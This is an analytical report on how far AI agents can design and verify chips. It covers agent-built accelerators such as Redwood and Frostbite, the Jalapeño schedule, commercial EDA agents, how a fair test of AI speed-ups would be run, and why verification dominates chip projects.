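VerTQ had yet to run on a real device when Verkor described it, but in August 2026 Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced that its own AI-designed accelerator, Redwood, was already running on one. Redwood is for robots, drones and other machines that have to run AI models on little power. Two people wrote the architectural specification. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper on the project, the AI system then produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware and low-level programs in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. When the architects changed the specification, the system could usually rebuild and recheck the hardware within 48 hours.

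A low-power version called Redwood Nano runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz and answers requests with Llama and Qwen models of several billion parameters. Architect Labs demonstrated it live at the Design Automation Conference. This is better evidence than a simulation of a few dozen tokens, because producing sensible text requires the computing units, memory system, firmware and programs to work together through billions of operations. The company says the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs.

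Architect Labs says that Redwood would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at a little over half the power, which is about 3.4 times the performance per watt. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the Jetson figures are measurements of a real product, while the Redwood figures come from a model of how the design would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process. The model was adjusted to fit measurements from the FPGA.

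An FPGA can show how many clock cycles the accelerator needs for a given task, and much of that should carry over to a manufactured chip. But the chip's wires and transistors would be different, so the FPGA can't show how fast its clock would run or how much power it would draw. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns* warns against confusing a quick estimate of average power with the thermal and sign-off evidence that a final commitment needs. The projected advantage is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a fair amount, but in the same week Nvidia announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current improved model.

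Redwood is stronger evidence that AI agents can implement a chip architecture than that they can invent one. An architectural specification can determine much of what makes an accelerator fast, including how many computing units it has and how data moves between them. Architect Labs later described Redwood as a demonstration of what its system could do "given an architecture".

### Can agents come up with the architecture too?

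Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), published in November, describes Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set and an architecture that people did not supply. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs and let the AI agents use ten of them to tune the design. The agents read research papers, wrote simple models of candidate designs in Python, and settled on interaction nets, a way of computing that dates from 1990.

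An interaction net represents a program as a network of nodes and runs it by rewriting pairs of nodes. The rewrites never interfere with one another, so many can happen at once. Frostbite therefore doesn't need the complex circuits that an ordinary fast processor uses to find instructions it can safely run in parallel.

The agents first wrote a 141-page specification, but when they turned it into a circuit, many of its numbers proved physically impossible. The team deleted the specification. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. One resulting feature, which nobody had requested, lets idle parts of the processor take work from busy neighbours and switch themselves off if there is none to take.

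Architect Labs reports that Frostbite does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. The figure was 6.02 on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 on the 15 they had not seen. The lower figure is the better guide to how the processor would do on other software. The company calls its comparison core modern but won't name it, for legal reasons, and TechSpot describes it as a simple design like the small cores that handle background tasks in phones. Existing software won't run on Frostbite. The design is a 7-nanometre layout (Dosi, 2026, *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt*), and all the power figures come from simulation.

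Even with those reservations, Frostbite is the best evidence so far that agents can search for an architecture as well as implement one. The idea behind it was 36 years old, but much of a human architect's work is turning neglected ideas into working hardware.

Agents have also improved parts of conventional processors, where the gains are smaller but the comparison is stricter. According to a summary on ScienceToStartup, ArchAgent searches for better policies, the rules a processor uses to make decisions such as which data to keep in nearby memory. In two days, without human help, it found a policy that let a multi-core processor complete 5.3% more instructions per cycle on a set of Google workloads than the best earlier policy did. On an older, much-studied set of programs, the gain was 0.9% after 18 days, about as much as the previous best policy had gained over its predecessor. The agents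 worked three to five times as fast as people had.

Other agents design accelerators for specific programs. *A3D* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that does this without human intervention for complex scientific programs, such as one that simulates the motion of molecules. The system produces a range of designs, from small and slow to large and fast, for a person to choose from.

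### What the person still did

The amount of human help varies widely among the projects described as "autonomous." Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) do not claim full autonomy in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, and they give the clearest record of who did what. At the University of Tokyo, they had agents turn a very simple RISC-V processor into one that can start three instructions per cycle and run them out of order.

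A person set the goal for each stage, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, the RTL, the tests and the analysis. For much of the project, a stronger model (one of OpenAI's GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5) assigned tasks and reviewed results, while a cheaper Qwen model did most of the work.

Itoh and Kadomoto counted the work behind three of the improvements in the final processor. The person sent 11 messages to the coordinating agent, which issued 18 tasks and wrote 24 reviews. The workers produced 29 candidate designs. They ran 115 simulations, laid out designs for the FPGA 40 times and ran them on the physical board four times.

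Two board runs led a worker agent to reject one candidate more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result. The candidate had a more elaborate way of predicting which branch a program would take. It was faster than its predecessor over ten rounds of CoreMark but 10% slower over 8,000. Another worker then found that the processor fell into a slower state at round 238 and never left it, because a separate circuit that predicts when to delay reading from memory had begun delaying reads unnecessarily and could not revert.

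Without the long run, the agents would have had good reason to accept the slower design. The same weakness can affect tests of the agents themselves. HWE Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve a RISC-V processor, scores each design by multiplying its simulated CoreMark result per clock cycle by the clock rate that the layout tools predict. It checks that the processor works but, as Itoh and Kadomoto point out, never runs the design on a board, so the reliability of an agent's score depends on how long the simulation runs.

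The final processor scored 5.61 CoreMark per megahertz, 12% above NaxRiscv, the best of the open-source designs in the comparison. VerCore's published figures work out to about 2.2. But NaxRiscv runs at 155 MHz and the new processor at 130 MHz, so NaxRiscv still completes more work per second. It also uses less than half as much of the FPGA. Some of NaxRiscv's speed comes from a faster grade of FPGA, so the agents' processor is probably competitive, though large for its performance.

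| Design | What people supplied | How far the design got |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219 words of requirements, including the type of pipeline | Layout under academic rules |
| VerTQ | A one-page brief, the algorithm and a software version | FPGA layout, tested in simulation |
| Redwood | An architectural specification by two people | Running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | 25 test programs | Layout, tested in simulation |
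| Tokyo processor | A simple processor, goals, suggestions and approvals | Running on an FPGA |

People gave Frostbite's agents the least detail, but in every case people decided what the design was for and what would count as good, and they had to review the results. The Verkor team found that human review was the main bottleneck once its agent could handle large tasks. The only remedy it has found is for designers to think through the important limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts.

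### How far is this from a leading accelerator?

The die of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, has an area of 814 square millimetres. That is about 140 times the estimated area of VerTQ and about 166,000 times the area of VerCore's layout.

The ratio overstates the gap, because an accelerator consists largely of the same units repeated many times. The Verkor team estimates that VerTQ would grow from about 2 square millimetres with one attention unit to 18 with 32, and the agent has to design the unit only once. The hard part is supplying all the copies with data and power, removing the heat and connecting the chip to its neighbours. No published agent design has yet dealt with these problems at the scale of a data-centre chip. Krishna and colleagues say that their agent can navigate millions of lines of Verilog and that it fixed faults in a much more complex processor than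 VerCore, but that it needs architects experienced in that kind of design to get good results.

The difference in manufacturing process is harder to dismiss. Jalapeño is a 3-nanometre chip, while the agents' designs used academic design rules, estimates for older processes, or FPGAs. An FPGA's maker has already solved most of the electrical problems that a new layout raises, and fixing a mistake only requires running the tools again. A set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0*.

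The agents compare better on originality, because leading accelerators are often careful arrangements of familiar parts. Agents are well suited to decisions like the size of the multiplier grids in Google's second TPU, since they can build and measure every option, as Design Conductor did with its branches. They still need someone to give them the right programs to measure.

Agents have produced small designs that went to a factory. Itoh and Kadomoto mention ChatCPU, a language-model system whose creators reported the tape-out of a RISC-V processor in 2024. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a group of agents on evenings and weekends, took a small design with machine-checked proofs from nothing to tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a shared manufacturing run, in which many customers split the cost of the masks, so a failure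 would have been cheap.

Krishna and colleagues expect teams using agents like theirs to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, down from 18 to 36 months today. Jalapeño took nine months, according to OpenAI, with AI helping a team of human engineers.

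## How much has AI sped up commercial chip projects?

The best-known evidence that AI already shortens chip projects is Jalapeño, which went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI believes that no other advanced, high-performance custom chip has done this faster. The experts interviewed for Huxiu put the usual design cycle at about two years, which suggests that Jalapeño's was about 15 months shorter, provided both figures start from the same point. But AI is only one of three reasons OpenAI gives for the speed. The others are close work between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's expertise in implementation.

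### Nine months or sixteen?

Shan and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis date the tape-out to November 2025. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by OpenAI's engineers, the nine months run from the first RTL, which would date the first RTL to about February 2025, and the team had an architecture concept in late 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the work had begun more than a year earlier, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to design its own AI chips* (2025). That fits the date Shan and colleagues give for the first hires.

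| Where the count starts | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First members of the team hired | Mid-2024 | 16 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | 11 to 13 |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 |

The best figure to compare with Huxiu's two years is probably about one year, a saving of about half. Sixteen months is too long because it includes recruiting a team, which Nvidia and AMD don't have to do before each chip. The nine-month figure leaves out the time the team spent settling on an architecture. Huxiu's estimate probably includes some architecture work as well as physical design, since RTL and verification take up only 12 to 14 months of it. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, also reports a saving of about half after speaking to OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho.

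The nine-month figure also depends on when the count stops. By August 2026 the factory was already making B0, a revised version of the chip that Shan and colleagues say delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt than the version from November. The peak speed they give for B0 is the one OpenAI presented for Jalapeño at the conference, so B0 is probably the version OpenAI will deploy. If so, engineers were still improving the design after the nine months were up. Such revisions are common in the industry, but a team that expects to make one can tape out its first version sooner.

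### What AI did on Jalapeño

People made the large decisions. OpenAI's engineers did the core design and Broadcom provided specialised knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The standard EDA tools still handled sign-off. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* noted that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

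OpenAI has since given more detail, mostly about arithmetic circuits. Its president, Greg Brockman, had earlier described the method on the company's podcast, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. The team gave a model a large amount of computing power to look for further improvements to components that people had already optimised. Brockman said the model found changes that would have taken human designers weeks.

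Shan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures showing that the vector units shrank by 8% and the matrix engine by 10%. Vector units apply one operation to many numbers at once, and the matrix engine is the grid of multipliers that does most of the arithmetic. The new blocks also had better timing and power than the ones they replaced, though OpenAI did not specify the voltage and temperature at which it compared them.

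At the conference, the engineers reported a much larger gain of 56% over a human baseline on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. A big gain on a small circuit is a smaller gain for the unit that contains it, and smaller still for the whole chip. For example, if the matrix engine took up 30% of the compute die and the vector units 10% (both figures are invented), the two reductions would free less than 4% of the die. Saving that much area is worthwhile on a chip that OpenAI plans to make in large numbers, but it isn't a saving in time.

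Shrinking circuits can still help a schedule. If a block is too big, engineers have to shrink it, drop something else or delay the tape-out. OpenAI says the optimised circuits let the team fit in more computing power "on schedule". But without AI, the team might have taped out on the same day with a slightly slower chip. Intel's engineers similarly used better software to design bigger processors rather than to finish sooner.

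AI's help with the rounds of design, measurement and verification is more relevant to the nine months. ServeTheHome reports that the engineers started without a complete specification. They measured each version of the design on simulated workloads, used the results to revise the RTL, and made major changes until the day they froze it. Late changes are normally risky because the team has to repeat its tests with little time left to fix any problems. If AI shortened those rounds, it could have saved months or given the team longer to improve the chip. But OpenAI gave no figure in its August account for how much shorter they became.

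There are more numbers for the software. Each operation in a language model needs a kernel, a small program written to suit a particular chip, and a new accelerator is of little use until it has good ones. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of its GPT-OSS model, AI-generated kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those its experts had written. The team also used its coding agent, Codex, to reach high performance within two months on three outside or open models that were not in the original plan.

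Shan and colleagues watched throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. OpenAI had no kernels for the form of attention that DeepSeek's models use until the benchmark required them, and Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. Shan and colleagues also note that Nvidia's Rubin chip taped out a month before Jalapeño, yet fewer Rubin results were public. OpenAI's software work therefore looks unusually fast, and AI is a likely reason. But this work came after tape-out, so most of it cannot explain the nine months.

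### Why else might the project have been fast?

Shan and colleagues think the schedule shows that AI accelerates chip design. In the same passage, they say that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and has an exceptionally good team, all of which would have shortened the project even without AI.

Broadcom's role may matter just as much. It had already worked with Google on several generations of TPU, so its engineers knew how to take a large accelerator through physical design. A company with such a partner can reuse proven memory and networking circuits, which are hard to get right and bring little advantage if redesigned.

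The team also wrote hardware in XLS, an open-source system that began at Google. Engineers describe a circuit in a compact language, and XLS generates the Verilog and divides the work into clock cycles. They write less code and can make late changes more easily. XLS is an ordinary compiler, not a neural network. The team also used a simulator to test software before running it on real hardware. According to Shan and colleagues, the simulator predicted the chip's performance to within 5%. OpenAI was also its own customer and had no older chips to stay compatible with.

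Google's first TPU shows how fast such a project could be before any of today's AI existed. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit* (Sato, Young and Patterson, 2017) says that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. That included manufacturing, which OpenAI's nine-month figure excludes. The first TPU was a far simpler chip on an older process, so it doesn't show that people could have designed Jalapeño in nine months. But like Jalapeño, it was a company's first accelerator, built very quickly for its own data centres.

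AI probably saved the Jalapeño team at least some weeks and may have saved several months, but nobody has published enough to separate its effect from those of other factors. In an outside inspection in 2026, Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs at the lab, though OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They could confirm that the finished chip worked and was fast, but not how long the design would have taken in 2025 without AI.

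### Nvidia, Google and AMD

Companies that have designed many chips can better judge what has changed. Nvidia's clearest example is the program Bill Dally described, which moves the company's standard cells to a new manufacturing process. HPCwire's *Nvidia R&D Chief on How AI is Improving Chip Design* (2022) reports an earlier version of his account. Running on a few GPUs for a few days, the program completed 92% of the cells without breaking any rules, and people did the rest.

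This makes one task much faster, saving about 80 months of one person's work each time Nvidia adopts a new process. Every chip on that process can then use the library. A chip is finished sooner only if its designers would otherwise have had to wait for the cells. If the old team would have finished the cells in time anyway, the program only saves money.

Nvidia has also put circuits designed by AI into products. *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 of them, and that the best AI-designed adder took up 25% less area than one from a commercial tool at the same speed. This is a proper comparison with an existing method, but the gain is again in area rather than design time. Dally has said that Nvidia is a long way from asking AI for a whole GPU, which suggests that the company regards its AI systems as separate tools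 for separate jobs.

Google's best-documented example apart from AlphaChip is smaller still. It comes from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, software scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the system to the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix unit, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The system removed some bits that the circuit did not need, the TPU's designers checked the change, and Google put it into a forthcoming chip.

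According to the paper, the synthesis tools, which run later in the process, independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Making the correction earlier can still save engineers some work, but this example is better evidence that AI can safely edit a commercial accelerator's RTL than that such edits save time. Google has not said how many weeks AlphaEvolve or AlphaChip took off a schedule.

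The boldest figures for an established company come from Synopsys (2026), which announced in January that its AI tools had roughly doubled AMD's productivity in design and verification, halved the time to sign-off and cut overall design costs to a fifth. These measures are more relevant here than the area of an adder, but they are hard to reconcile. Doubling productivity would only halve the cost of labour, so the rest of the saving must come from something else. The halved time to sign-off, like Jalapeño's nine months, means little without a baseline.

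OpenAI has also worked with AMD. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes using the approach from Jalapeño on AMD's hardware. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports a claim that a year's worth of chip development "allegedly" fitted into less than five months. The 14% figure combines power, performance and area (PPA), so it depends on how much weight each gets. If the five months were for a complete GPU, this would be a more impressive case than Jalapeño, but saving time on some of a GPU's circuits would not necessarily bring its launch forward by the same amount.

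### The agents that EDA companies sell

Most chip companies will get AI through the suppliers of their design software. The three largest suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all presented new agents at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) describes a shift from assistants that help with one task to agents that work alone for long periods. Synopsys showed an agent for verification, Cadence added an agent called AuraStack to a set of agents meant to cover everything from the chip to the complete system, and Siemens added agents that check their own work.

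These agents use the older tools, as Verkor's agent and OpenLayout do. The simulator still calculates what the circuit does, and the layout software still places the cells and routes the wires. This is sensible, because engineers trust those programs and a language model would be a poor replacement for a timing calculation, but it limits the speed-up. If a layout run takes a day, an agent can start it at midnight, run ten versions side by side or need fewer attempts, but each run still takes a day.

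The suppliers' figures mostly cover single stages and are given as "up to" some amount. Synopsys reported in July that a debugging agent had cut debugging cycle time by up to 40% in early results. If a project spent a quarter of its length waiting on debugging, a 40% cut would shorten the whole project by 10%. Burke reports Synopsys's claim that its verification agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster. Applied to a whole project, that speedup would reduce Huxiu's 12 to 14 months to about eight days. Neither AMD's halved time to sign-off nor Jalapeño's nine months is close to that, so the figure must describe particular tasks on which the agent did very well.

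Cadence has trained a group of models, called Maestro, specifically to run its agents. Downing (2026), in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, reports Cadence's claim that Maestro gets up to 30% better results than a general-purpose model and does up to five times as much work for the same amount of text processed. Customers can run the models on their own computers and train them further on their own designs, which matters to companies that won't send unreleased designs to anyone else. The comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't show how either compares with an engineer.

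Many of the new products had barely reached customers by December 2026.

| Product | What it is | Latest announced status |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys workflows on Microsoft Discovery | Agents for design tasks such as debugging | In use at AMD, open to others for evaluation since July |
| Synopsys Autopilot | Seven specialised agents that can work with a customer's own | General release planned by the end of 2026 |
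| Cadence Maestro | Models trained to run Cadence's agents | Early access for selected customers in the last quarter of 2026 |
| GPT-Synopsys | An OpenAI model trained to use Synopsys's tools | In development under an agreement from September |

The date for Autopilot comes from *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). A team that began writing RTL with Autopilot in January 2027 and matched Jalapeño's pace would tape out that autumn, so these products could not yet have been tested on a whole project.

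GPT-Synopsys may turn out to be the most important of them. On 30 September, Synopsys and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to work together as preferred partners. *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI receives a licence to Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and that the companies will market it together and share the revenue. An engineer will be able to give a design goal to agents that run the tools, interpret the results and make changes until they have a checked result for the engineer to review.

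Li and colleagues suspected that general-purpose models are at a disadvantage because they have probably seen few scripts for commercial layout software. The licence could remove that disadvantage, since a model that practises on the tools and learns from whether each run succeeds should make far fewer mistakes. The agreement also ties OpenAI more closely to conventional EDA tools, because the model is meant to be an expert at using them.

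OpenAI now also has a commercial reason to talk up AI's part in Jalapeño, because it will earn money when other chip designers adopt the same way of working. Its figures may still be right, but they should be treated with the same caution as a supplier's.

### What would a fair test need?

Almost all the evidence about whole projects is statements by companies with something to sell. The studies that compared AI with people or older tools on the same job covered only single circuits, layouts or kernels, and the companies usually ran those studies themselves. Measuring how much time AI saves on a project would require a whole chip's schedule and a good estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI.

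Engineers' impressions, even honest ones, are a poor substitute for measuring how much AI speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is a reason for caution about any survey of engineers' productivity.

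The ideal test of how much AI speeds up chip design would have two equally good teams design a chip from the same specification, with the same budget and EDA tools, but give AI to only one of them. Each team's time would be measured from the same starting event until its chip was ready for volume production, so that it included any revisions after a hasty tape-out. Both chips would have to reach the same power, performance and area. Modern chips cost too much for anyone to run this test once, let alone the several times needed to separate AI's effect from luck.

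A cheaper version would use the method of the programming study. Each block of a chip like the TPU has its own owner, so a company could randomly choose which owners may use AI. It could then record how many hours and days each block took to pass sign-off, its quality after routing, and the number of faults found later. Two or three chips would provide more than a hundred blocks. The groups would not be perfectly separate, because an owner with AI might find a fault in someone else's block, but the evidence would still be much better than anything available now.

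The time saved on individual blocks would not directly show how much time AI saved on the whole project, because tape-out has to wait for the slowest block. If AI halved the time for 39 of 40 blocks but did nothing for the slowest, the chip would not tape out any earlier. The company would also have to record which task was holding up tape-out each week, and whether AI had shortened that task or only tasks that weren't causing the delay.

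Companies could provide useful evidence without running an experiment by publishing the dates of their project milestones. Nvidia, AMD and Google have designed many generations of chips, and they know the dates of each one's architecture, first RTL, RTL freeze, tape-out and release for production. If the gaps between those dates began to shrink at several companies when their teams adopted AI, even as the chips kept growing, it would be hard to attribute the speedup to one talented team. OpenAI can't supply such a series yet. It has a second chip deep in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, but that project started with an experienced team, working software and an architecture to build on, so it ought to go faster than Jalapeño even if AI had not improved.

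## Why does checking a design take so long?

Verification often delays tape-out because nobody can test a chip on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

An adder is also an easy case because its answer depends only on its current inputs. Most circuits have memory, so their behaviour also depends on earlier inputs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* reports that the small design one person took to tape-out in 2026 has 1,468 flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. Those bits have 2^1,468 possible combinations, a number with 442 digits. The circuit could never reach most of them, but checking the design includes working out which ones it can reach.

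### Simulation, proof and emulation

Engineers check a design mostly by simulating the RTL and comparing the results with those of a reference model, a separate and usually simpler program that calculates the right answers. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains that software generates most of the tests. Engineers define what counts as a legal input, such as a valid address or packet format, and the software produces millions of random inputs within those rules. Running all the tests for a complex chip once can take thousands of processor-hours.

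Random testing could go on forever, so teams set coverage targets to help them decide when to stop. The simulator records which lines of RTL have run, which way each branch has gone and which signals have switched between 0 and 1. Low coverage means that the tests have missed part of the design, but even tests with high coverage can miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line with numbers that don't expose the fault. *VeriSegue* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports random tests of AxCore, a published matrix engine for AI accelerators. The tests covered 99.8% of the points that a test might be able to reach, but on average exposed only 2.6 of the design's ten known faults.

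Formal proof can cover every input. An engineer writes down a property, for example that a certain signal never stays on for more than three cycles, and the tool searches for a sequence of inputs that would violate it. If it finds one, it shows how the failure happens. If it can prove that none exists, the property holds even for inputs that nobody thought of testing. A modern tool can prove a 64-bit adder correct in seconds, because it analyzes the circuit's structure instead of trying every pair of numbers.

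Memory makes this much harder, because the tool has to follow the circuit from one clock cycle to the next and the possibilities multiply with each cycle. As He and colleagues note, such a search becomes unmanageable if it starts from reset on a processor with 100,000 lines of code. Formal tools therefore work best on self-contained pieces, such as the control logic for a communication protocol. Even then, a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down.

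Some faults appear only after real software has run for billions of cycles, which would take too long in a simulator. To find them, engineers use emulation, in which FPGAs or purpose-built machines imitate the circuit. Siemens (2026) announced in April that its equipment had run trillions of cycles of an Nvidia design in days, before the chip existed. But a finished chip running at 1 GHz completes a trillion cycles in 17 minutes, so days of emulation may cover less than a day of normal use. Emulation also tests only the software that people choose to run, and an emulator's timing and power use differ from those of the manufactured chip.

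A team can check a design thoroughly and still miss a fault. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that reach their coverage targets, pass their formal checks and start their software in emulation, but then fail in use. These failures often involve several areas at once, such as firmware, power and security, which different teams had checked separately.

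### How often do chips fail, and what does it cost?

Most statistics on verification come from a long-running survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification tools. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* gives the latest results, from 320 people working on custom chips and 284 working on FPGAs. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. If AI did all the other work instantly but verification stayed the same, a typical project would still take about half as long as it does now.

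In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of participants working on custom chips said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. From 2010 to 2020 the figure was almost always between 30% and 33%, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The survey began recruiting participants differently in 2024, and Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against comparing exact figures across that change. The drop since 2024 is more reliable. With 320 answers, the margin of error on the 5% is only two or three percentage points.

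This doesn't mean engineers have become worse at verification. Many of the participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to check. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* also points to carmakers and cloud companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, with little experience of what goes wrong.

Some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four re-spins, or revised versions of a chip, according to Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. These companies can look for the remaining faults in real silicon, which runs tests far faster than a simulator.

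Logic and functional errors are still a major cause of re-spins. Participants in the 2026 survey also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocks and timing, and Siemens warns against blaming any single factor for the low success rate. In an earlier round of the survey, about half of the failures came from logic or functional flaws, according to SemiWiki. Schirrmeister said that the 2024 survey linked 70% of re-spins to design errors that resulted from specification changes. He attributed these errors to people misunderstanding the specification. If he is right, the RTL in many failed chips worked as its designer intended, but the designer had misunderstood what the chip should do.

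A second version needs new masks, which have become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis puts a full set at a little over $1 million for a 28-nanometre process, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and up to about $40 million at 3 nanometres. The delay can cost even more. Wong and colleagues say that manufacturing takes three to four months, and that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars in the current AI market. Before manufacturing can start again, engineers have to find the fault, correct the design and repeat many of their checks.

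These costs help explain why verification takes so long. If a re-spin would delay a chip by six months, another month of checking saves time on average when it reduces the chance of a re-spin by more than 17 percentage points. A smaller reduction may still be worth the month, because a re-spin also means paying for new masks and losing sales.

### Are ideas or reliable answers in short supply?

*When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break* argues that the bottleneck is feedback architects can trust, because they can already think of more designs than they can evaluate. On this view, an AI that only adds more designs will lengthen the queue for evaluation.

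Quick feedback is often wrong because it leaves things out. The chapter breaks down the energy that a chip uses like this:

total energy = computing + memory + connections + control + leakage

An estimate that counts only the energy used for computing will favour a design that does less arithmetic, even if that design moves more data and uses more energy overall. Tools used at the end of the design process can measure much more of the total, but they can take days to run, and by then the team may have spent months on a choice that the results rule out.

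In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 1,000 designs, ten of which are real improvements, and a quick estimate judges 90% of designs correctly. Nine of the good designs pass, along with 99 of the bad ones. If accurately evaluating each design that passes takes a day, the team needs 108 days to find nine improvements, or 12 days for each. If the agent proposes 10,000 designs of the same quality, the team can find ten times as many improvements, but each still takes 12 days of evaluation. Raising the accuracy of the quick estimate to 99% would reduce that to two days.

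Proposing better designs would help just as much, though. If 100 of the 1,000 designs were improvements, the original estimate would pass 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so each improvement would again take two days to find. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that proposes more designs without making them better. Teams can also run evaluations in parallel if they can pay for the computers and software licences, and machine learning can improve the quick estimates, which is the aim of Chen's placement research.

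Companies can also make feedback easier to interpret by changing less at once. For years, Intel alternated between moving an existing design to a new manufacturing process and putting a new design on a process it already understood, so it took on the two risks separately. If AI changed the architecture, circuits and software together in every round, engineers would find it harder to tell which change had caused a problem.

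Feedback can also be wrong because the test contains the same mistake as the design. An agent given Wang's ambiguous requirement to "preserve throughput" might aim for an average rate, design a circuit that stalls during bursts of traffic, and write a test that measures the average, so the circuit would pass. Human engineers make such mistakes too, so chip companies often assign design and verification to different people. Two copies of one language model are a weaker safeguard, because they are likely to misread a requirement in the same way.

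A reference model written by somebody else makes checking easier, as when Verkor's agent checked its processor against Spike. New kinds of accelerator often lack one, and the designers' own model may not be independent enough. AxCore's software model reproduced a hardware fault in which numbers that became too large wrapped around to wrong values, so the model and the hardware would have agreed on the wrong answer. He et al. exposed such faults by writing a separate model of only 82 lines that used exact arithmetic, but somebody first had to realise that it was needed.

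### Can AI do the checking too?

If AI also automates verification, feedback may no longer be scarce. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports a survey in which 82.8% of participants already use AI for verification beyond pilot projects, though this includes older kinds of machine learning. They use it mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. Only 9.0% have integrated it broadly across their verification work, and the main obstacles are connecting it to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results. Braun's *KI darf in der Chip-Verifikation nie das letzte Wort haben* (2026) reports that executives on a panel at a Siemens event in Munich agreed that AI should make verification engineers faster but never replace them.

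VeriSegue, a system He and colleagues described in November 2026, is better evidence of what AI can do because they compared it with other methods on the same designs. It uses two language models. A small one on a local computer writes short test programs and is rewarded for reaching parts of the design that earlier tests missed. It soon stops reaching new parts because some circuits become active only after long, exact preparation. For example, a program has to set up several levels of tables in memory before it can test how a processor translates memory addresses.

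When progress stalls, a large model reads the RTL that leads to an unreached branch and writes the setup needed to reach it. Every test runs on both the RTL and a reference model. If the results agree, the test counts towards coverage, and if they differ, the system records a possible bug. The small model then starts again from the states the large one reached.

He and colleagues compared VeriSegue with FLAME, an earlier system that also uses a language model. They gave each system an hour for a processor and 200 minutes for Gemmini, an AI accelerator. The last column shows how much VeriSegue covered of a list of functions the researchers wanted to test.

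| Design | RTL coverage, FLAME | RTL coverage, VeriSegue | Listed functions, VeriSegue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketChip, a simple processor | 51.1% | 72.3% | 99.6% |
| CVA6, a processor new to the system | 54.4% | 67.5% | 100% |
| SonicBOOM, a more complex processor | 48.1% | 57.8% | 100% |
| Gemmini | 63.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% |

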